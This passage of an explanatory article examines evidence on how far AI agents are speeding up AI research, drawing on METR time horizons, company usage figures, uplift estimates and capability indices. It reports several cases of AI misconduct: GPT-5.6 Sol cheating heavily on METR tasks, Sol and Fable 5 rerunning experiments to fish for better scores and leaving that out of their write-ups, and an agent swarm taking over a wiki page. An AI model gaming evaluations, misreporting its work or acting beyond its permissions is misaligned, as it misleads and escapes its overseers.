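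Spending on agents is a somewhat better guide, because the chips that run them could be used for something else. The median OpenAI researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000, roughly a professional salary. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. The company's costs are presumably lower than its list prices, and researchers may well be less careful with computing power they don't pay for. But a company short of chips would be unlikely to allow this much use if it thought the agents were useless.

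OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal, set in autumn 2025, of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The definition of an intern is modest, and the agents still seem to need a lot of help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes needed at least one human intervention.

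Researchers are also handing over a wider range of work. OpenAI used another Epoch AI scheme, which divides AI R&D into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating, to sort the tokens its agents produced. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, with technical help and monitoring of training runs growing notably, but high-level planning was still a very small share. Token counts may exaggerate the gap between coding and planning, because a program can run to thousands of lines and a decision to drop a project can be stated in one sentence.

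Some of OpenAI's most convincing evidence is anecdotal. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal channel for technical support also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel to which they moved. This suggests that agents now do work that people used to do, which neither running time nor lines of code can establish.

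### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

AI could do most of the work without making research several times faster, partly because people use AI for things they would otherwise have left undone.

A hypothetical team used to complete 100 equally long tasks a month, one after another. It now gives 40 of them to AI, which finishes them almost at once, and also has AI do 100 extra tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. AI now does 140 of the 200 tasks, or 70%. But people still do 60 of the original 100 at the old pace, so the team finishes its original work only about 1.7 times as fast. Someone who knew only the 70% figure might have guessed that the team was working more than three times as fast.

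Extra work of this kind is common. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic employees said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks that nobody would have done otherwise, such as building convenient but inessential tools and exploring ideas that weren't worth a person's time. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic says the work would not have happened without Claude, so the fixes did not save it four years of labor.

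A count of tasks also gives trivial ones the same weight as vital ones. When a task becomes easier, people do more of it, until the next one is barely worth doing. An AI that tidied up a thousand old files would score high on this count but contribute almost nothing to the next model. Conversely, if AI did only 5% of the tasks but one of them produced the year's best idea, its share of tasks would badly understate its contribution.

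Growth in output may also have other causes. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. The company links this to wider use of agents, but adds that its computing power has grown significantly since 2025. Researchers with more chips would have run more experiments even without agents, and OpenAI did not try to separate the two effects.

At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. At Anthropic, people set the goal but often no longer need to specify the method, and the company says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals. If choosing well matters more than anything else in research, AI could do 95% of the work while people still do the most important part.

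Anthropic reasonably argues that Claude lets people direct far more work than before, even if it never learns to choose good problems. The company says that big new ideas in AI come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says Claude does this work well, so people can spend nearly all their time choosing problems.

How much more employees can get done with AI agents depends on how much attention the employees can give them. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Many employees now build tools to keep track of agents, which the study calls "meta-work". Anthropic has said that its staff, working with capable models, come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue. More output from agents doesn't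 help much unless the agents also get better at flagging the results worth reading.

### What the companies have not disclosed

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues concluded in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (October 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, that it was unclear how much AI was accelerating AI research. They found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found no systematic reporting by AI companies or leading chip suppliers of the share of research that AI has automated, the compute used for experiments directed by AI, or how much of the improvement in new models comes from AI's ideas.

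Anthropic's index is an early measure of the share of research done by AI, though it comes from one company using a prototype method. Anthropic has also published figures on the compute used for safety work. In one week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute and about 12% of the compute for AI-driven AI R&D. These figures don't give the share of all AI R&D compute that went to AI-driven work, but they imply that it was at most about half, and it could have been anywhere below that. If it had been more than half, the safety portion of AI-driven work alone would have exceeded 6% of the total.

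Nobody has published figures on where the ideas behind new models came from, and this is probably the most important gap in the evidence. If most of the improvement in a new model came from ideas that AI proposed, that would be strong evidence of feedback, even if people still wrote half the code. This share would be hard to measure because a researcher may get an idea while reading an AI agent's analysis, in which case the idea comes partly from each.

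METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI R&D at Anthropic and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found people remain in control and much of AI's contribution comes from its use as a research assistant, with "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Readers can't check most of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

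Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, publishing the best evidence about the feedback loop may also be the most dangerous.

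Companies had been more open with METR when it studied the risk that AI agents inside companies might go rogue. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in that pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of them redacted information that mattered to the conclusions. Companies seem more willing to let outsiders describe the dangers of their agents than to reveal how those agents speed up research.

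AI companies are not always open about the dangers. In the same week that OpenAI published its research figures, Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it. OpenAI says the law should require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

With so little data from inside the companies, people tend to rely on benchmarks, standard tests of what AI systems can do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that these may not reflect how much work AI does in practice. Among other measures, they propose tracking the share of AI R&D spending that goes to capital rather than labour. A company that was replacing researchers with AI would probably spend a growing share of its research budget on computing power, but so would a company that was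 just running bigger experiments.

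## How well AI does research on its own

AI does much of the daily work at AI companies, but mostly under human direction. Researchers have tested how much it can do without that direction, on tasks ranging from fixing a program, where a computer can check the answer, to inventing a new training method, where even experts may disagree about whether the result is good.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and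 METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 12 hours. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is also an average over very uneven results. On tasks roughly as long as its horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

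Time horizons rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 (Clark, *Import AI 455*, 2026). The rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours took just under three years, a doubling every four to five months. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days, or about six and a half months, over the longer period since GPT-2. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months.

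The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times were twice too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend could still be wrong if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

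Since May 2026, METR has warned that its existing tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. To estimate an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the agent fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so its 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR could say only that the next notable model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

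Cheating is another problem. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. Buntz reports that Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post about the evaluation.

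METR has since added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. The title of its November update describes the situation well: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

### Research tasks inside the companies

METR's tasks are cleaner than most real work. They come with full instructions and a test that a computer can score, and the people METR times are new to the project. An employee who knows the code well might do the same job much faster. One of the method's developers wrote for METR in January 2026 that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

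OpenAI has published results for tasks that its own researchers gave to agents. In October 2026, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Despite this fast improvement, the results imply that the agents' 50% horizon (the task length at which they succeed half the time) was still below four hours on OpenAI's real research work. METR had measured a 12-hour horizon for a public model eight months earlier.

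In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues the gap is even larger at higher reliability. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the chart.

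Some of this gap comes from whom METR timed. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field might work up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers in METR's tests, which would still leave a factor of three or four. Messier tasks could account for some of the rest, since METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it only has to pass an automatic test. Naam's argument is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of a researcher's job. It is weaker evidence about the long-run trend, because five months is a short period and the companies' data depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over.

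Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. This can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, because another copy of Claude judges whether a session succeeded and Anthropic doesn't sort the sessions by how long a person would need. In one session, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, which took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

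### Experiments with a fixed score

AI does best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can measure progress towards it. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system, and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

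The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. Engineers have already spent years removing waste from real training code, so the result doesn't mean that Claude could train a frontier model 52 times faster. Anthropic therefore puts more weight on the comparisons between models and with the human researcher, since the models and the researcher all started from the same code.

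Google DeepMind put this kind of ability to practical use in AlphaEvolve, a system it announced in 2025. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a routine that divides large matrix multiplications, the main calculation in training, into pieces that suit Google's chips. This made these multiplications 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

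Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so this is a closed loop in which the AI sped up the training of its own model family. But the gain was small, since a 100-day training run would finish one day sooner. Speeding up the operation by 23% cut total training time by only 1%, which suggests that the operation took up about a twentieth of that time and that even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. People also chose the target and set up the test. The most striking benefit may have been to the engineers, since Google DeepMind reported that such optimisation took days of automated experiments instead of months of expert work.

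OpenAI has given AI a larger part of the process. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* (2026), Sol worked from a "fairly underspecified prompt" to carry out Luna's post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Sol found suitable training settings, selected the chips and ran the training script. This is useful work that used to take up researchers' time, but it is much less than inventing a better training method. Sol was also training a smaller, weaker model than itself.

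### A project that agents designed themselves

In the AlphaEvolve and code-speed tests, the AI searched for a better version of a program it already had. Anthropic went further in April 2026 by giving a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments, shared their findings and decided what to try next.

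Anthropic measured success on a scale from the weak model's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60 and the strong model trained on correct answers scored 80, a method that got the strong model to 70 using only the weak model's supervision would have closed half the gap. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power.

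The agents worked for about 800 hours in total, while two people working a normal week put in about 80. This difference matters less than it would in a contest between people, because a company can start more agents whenever it has the chips. At about $22 an hour, the agents were also cheap compared with AI researchers.

The bigger weakness is that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may have found a method that suited the experiment's models and data without learning much about supervision in general. Human researchers can make the same mistake, but an agent that tries hundreds of ideas against one score has many more chances to find something that works only in that experiment. People had also picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and a clear score is often the hardest thing to find in a new area of research.

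### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested research judgement more directly. It reviewed sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments where the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It then showed different Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them suggest what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

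Anthropic tested whether Claude models could improve on its researchers' choices at moments when the researchers had chosen badly. The suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, was better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's was better 64% of the time in April 2026. The test included only bad choices, so these results don't show that Claude had better judgement than the researchers overall. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

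The second result also helps rule out the possibility that the judge simply preferred answers written by Claude, since the models should then have done well on both sets. The improvement from 51% to 64% on the same moments is therefore probably real.

Even so, Claude's choices are probably not good enough to justify letting it make all of these decisions. If it wins 64% of the time when the researcher is wrong and 20% when the researcher is right, the researcher would have to be wrong at about two-thirds of these moments before Claude's choices were better more than half the time overall. Claude could still be very useful as an adviser, because a researcher who can recognise a better suggestion can take it and ignore the others.

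Choosing the next step in a debugging session is also a fairly small decision. The researcher has already decided that the problem is worth solving, and usually finds out within hours whether the choice was good. Someone deciding which new training method to pursue may have to wait months.

### Inventing a new method

Epoch AI built InnovationEval to test whether AI could carry out a whole research project. An agent must invent a training method that improves a model as much as one from a recent human-written paper the agent has never seen. For the first version, Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

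Neither method came close to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and with equal training time it achieved 15%. The small improvement seems to have come from copying methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. When they got stuck, they repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Someone using these agents would have to check every result, which would use up much of the time the agents were meant to save.

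Epoch's follow-up tests don't really support the conclusion that AI can carry out research but can't come up with ideas. Newer models failed to match the SDPO paper's score, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly reconstructing SDPO from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to use SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Giving Fable 5 the text of the paper didn't close the gap. These models had access to the idea but could not make it work as well as its inventors had. Carrying out research also takes judgement, such as telling whether an experiment failed because the idea is bad or because the code has a mistake.

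The test is also harder than it may seem, because Epoch chose a paper whose method had worked, and most human ideas don't. If 100 human researchers had each received 3,000 hours of chip time and the same instructions, many would probably have failed too. A fair comparison would need a group of people doing the same task under the same limits. The results show that AI can't yet reliably produce an innovation like SDPO on request, but not how much worse it is than a typical researcher.

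*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) used a different design that doesn't need a single score. Agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Because the answers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned them in training. They had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power for each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then judged the results.

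The agents did all of the engineering without human help, but the authors, who judged the results, rejected both pieces of research. The authors knew the problems unusually well, so they were more likely than an overworked conference reviewer to notice a shallow answer. They had also spent a long time on their own solutions and may have judged any other approach too harshly. Two projects are too few to give a success rate, but strict judging alone does not easily explain why the agents finished the engineering and still had both pieces of research rejected.

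A much larger experiment had similar results. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (December 2026) reports that 936 AI agents produced 936 studies in 12 weeks, mostly about AI. People set broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses and methods. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' work scored higher for rigour, clarity and careful claims, but lower for novelty and significance. Only 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or way of framing a problem, compared with 89% of the human papers.

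That comparison probably favours the human researchers, because people tend to drop dull projects, whereas nearly every agent seems to have published its study. Even at a rate of 20%, the agents still produced about 187 studies with something new in them, out of 936, in three months. If agents become cheap enough, a low rate of new ideas might not matter much, as long as someone can pick out the good ones. But without human direction, the agents tended towards small models and minor variations on existing tests, so much of what was new may have had little value.

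### Whether judgement will catch up

Judgement may lag behind because of how developers train AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever leads to success. This works well when a computer can check thousands of answers quickly, but it is harder to use for training a model to choose a research direction, because success is difficult to define and slow to confirm.

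How easily work can be checked explains much, but not all, of how well AI agents do it. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. They succeeded at just 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users, even though programmers can test such code, so execution is still a problem too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that the agents also struggle to plan experiments, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

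Anthropic expects that research judgement, or "taste", may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, like explaining why a joke is funny or solving linguistic riddles, which earlier models did badly. The gain from 51% to 64% in choosing next steps fits this view, as does some of METR's latest evidence. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. A year ago the models' designs were "clearly below the bar", while those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar".

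But Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless a test could meet METR's standard without being useful. In another of METR's tasks, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish, because the people scoring them have to rely on their own judgement.

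The comparison with jokes and riddles is also somewhat weak. People have written down millions of jokes, and anyone can tell at once whether an explanation makes sense. Records of good and bad research decisions are much rarer, because someone has to run each project to find out what happens. AI companies may be able to fill this gap, since their agents now run huge numbers of experiments that leave records of what was tried and how it turned out. But most of those experiments are small, and the supervision project showed that a method can work almost perfectly in a small experiment and then fail on the models that matter.

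## How much faster AI research has become

AI agents are much better at running experiments than at choosing them, so they speed up some parts of research far more than others. The speed-up can therefore be large for a single task, smaller for a researcher's overall work, and smaller still for the rate at which a company's models improve.

*My picture of the present in AI*, from earlier in 2026, estimated a speed-up of about 1.6 times in engineering at a leading AI company, but only 1.15 to 1.2 times in overall AI progress. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the human work in research, and researchers also need chips for their experiments to develop better algorithms. Better algorithms, in turn, account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs and more data.

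### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it speeds up, and the same arithmetic applies to a researcher's job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the part that got faster, and *s* is how many times faster it got. Suppose AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times faster. That work now takes 8% of the original total and the other 20% takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 28% of the original time. The researcher is about 3.6 times faster. Making the same 80% a hundred times faster would raise this to only about 4.8 times, and no further speedup of that 80% could raise it above five.

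Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, which is unlikely once AI makes one kind of work take almost no time. Kwa shows this with the eightfold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic. Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of research, so the amount of code would also double rather than rise eightfold. Anthropic's staff must therefore be using code for things they once did in other ways, or writing code they would once have skipped. If the extra code replaces slower kinds of work, AI has sped up research more than Amdahl's law predicts. If it is mostly code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, it probably adds little value.

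### Trials and surveys

A randomised trial is the cleanest way to measure how much AI speeds up work on a task. In early 2025, METR had 16 open-source developers work on real programming tasks and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown finding is out of date. The developers' error of about 40 percentage points in judging their own speed still matters, because most estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers come from asking people. Kwa attributes part of the error to the developers' inexperience with AI, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff.

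METR repeated the trial later in 2025. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data suggesting that the newer tools did speed developers up, but the method no longer worked well because many developers didn't want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI don't take part, or hold back the tasks it would help with most, a trial underestimates how useful AI is.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. Value is the better guide to research progress. Someone who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes instead of two days has gained a lot of speed but very little value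 if the dashboard isn't important to the project.

Even the value figures may be too high. Respondents estimated in retrospect that their gain in March 2025 was 1.3 times, around when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The two groups were different, so the results don't strictly conflict, but the survey can't show whether people had become better at judging their own work. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the finished work of only two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

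Anthropic's staff gave higher figures. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams on Slack. The median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have considered the biases in their answers. In the model's system card, a technical report published in April, Anthropic put AI's effect on the company's overall pace of progress "well short of" a sustained doubling, and said the gains came mostly in engineering and much less in research judgement.

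METR (2026) criticized the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions, and concluded that the results were little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic's later polls have similar problems. By October, employees using its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because employees had put little effort into them.

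Kwa tried to avoid self-reports by working backwards from the amount of code. The calculation uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard way for economists to combine two inputs:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If β is a half and AI doesn't help with the other work, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

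The estimate of researcher uplift barely depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers would spend less of their time coding as it got easier, so the eightfold rise in code output would require AI to have made coding about 23 times faster. That would free up enough time to give an uplift of 2.75. If code is a very good replacement, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and AI would need to have made it only about four times faster, giving an uplift of about 3.1.

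The quality of the new code matters more. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If AI has made Anthropic's code just as wordy, and helps less with the most important code, the estimate falls to around two. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, although some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

### Converting researcher uplift into overall progress

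When a company's researchers become four times as productive, its models improve less than four times as fast, because the number of chips stays the same. People disagree about how much less. Anthropic suggested in the Mythos Preview system card that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which implies that researchers would need to be about 40 times as productive.

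Ryan Greenblatt disputes this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He defines a fourfold uplift as Anthropic being as productive now as it would be if its staff had no AI tools but could do everything, including thinking and sitting in meetings, four times as fast. This is a more demanding test than asking how long last week's work would have taken without AI, because without AI people would have chosen different work. It is also different from hiring four times as many people, which would help less than speeding up existing staff.

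Greenblatt then estimates how much faster research would go:

research speed = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

With the same chips and a fourfold uplift, research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times, as fast. But Greenblatt thinks research on algorithms drives two-thirds of AI progress, while the other third comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace would take a 5.3-fold uplift, approximately.

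Kwa expects research to go twice as fast at an uplift of about 3.5. This differs from Greenblatt's figure mostly because Kwa applies Greenblatt's formula to research speed alone, leaving out the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt also cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that seems to require an uplift of about eight for a doubling.

| Source | Researcher uplift needed | What doubles |
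|---|---|---|
| Kwa | About 3.5 times | The speed of AI R&D |
| Redwood Research | About 5.3 times | AI progress, including gains from larger training runs |
| AI Futures Project model | About 8 times | AI progress |
| Anthropic | About 40 times | Overall progress |

The gap between Anthropic's figure and the others is real. If the rest of Greenblatt's calculation is right, needing an uplift of 40 for a doubling implies an exponent on labour of about 0.25 instead of 0.55. The exponent is low if researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips, because making the researchers faster then doesn't help much. It is higher if they can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments and abandoning bad ones sooner. Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and over that range the uplift needed for a doubling falls from about 21 to about 3.7. Nobody has measured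 the exponent well enough to rule out either end.

Greenblatt suggests that if the poll mainly captured people's impressions, Anthropic may instead have meant that progress would double by the time the poll reached 40, whatever the true uplift was then. Outsiders can't tell whether it meant this because Anthropic did not publish its method.

Despite the size of this dispute, everyone involved could agree that overall progress had not doubled by the spring of 2026. Greenblatt guessed that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift of about 1.55, which by the same calculation makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 gives about 1.4, and even the fourfold gain in the poll gives only 1.75. The conversion matters more for future progress, because at an exponent of 0.55 a company whose researchers really are four times as productive is close to doubling its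 pace, while at 0.25 it is still far from doing so.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If AI is making research much faster, models should eventually improve faster too. The main measure of their progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates by combining scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. Because the index can include harder benchmarks, it can still track progress after models get nearly everything right on the easier ones.

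Scores on the index were already rising faster before AI did much research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the previous two years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. Epoch links the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning. In 2024 AI was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so it probably contributed little to the acceleration. A good human idea can evidently speed up progress as much as the feedback loop is now supposed to.

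Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 154 a year earlier. If the scale has not shifted since then, the gain was 20 points in a year, about 1.4 times the trend. But Epoch's margin of error for Gemini 3 Pro is 151.5 to 158.4, so the gain could have been as small as 16 points, slightly above the trend.

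Anthropic also calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, which includes private benchmarks, so its scores don't match Epoch's. When Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, it scored about six points above the company's earlier trend. Anthropic calculated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. Moving the starting point by one model more than doubles the estimate, so it is too fragile to support strong conclusions. Claude Opus 4.7 followed days later and scored only about one point above the old trend, but it was a weaker model than Mythos Preview, so its score is weak evidence about progress at the frontier.

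Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research done without significant help from AI. It also argued that even if AI had caused the jump in capabilities, earlier models would have been responsible, so the jump would not show that Mythos Preview itself speeds up research. Greenblatt thinks the opposite follows, because if weaker models had already sped research up that much, a stronger model should speed it up even more.

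By autumn there was more data, some of it from unreleased Anthropic models. In its November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other evidence, it judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The unreleased models make a big difference. As thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

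METR's estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's view that the lower figure may arise either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the acceleration is partly an artefact.

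A ratio like 1.9 is also meaningful only if every point on the index represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nobody knows whether going from 160 to 161 on a capability index is as big an improvement as going from 130 to 131. Suppose that models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 130. The rate of progress seems to have doubled, but if points above 110 are half as hard to gain, it has been steady. METR's result therefore means that Anthropic gained about as many points in one year as it used to gain in two, but not that its models' usefulness grew twice as fast.

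### Other explanations for the acceleration

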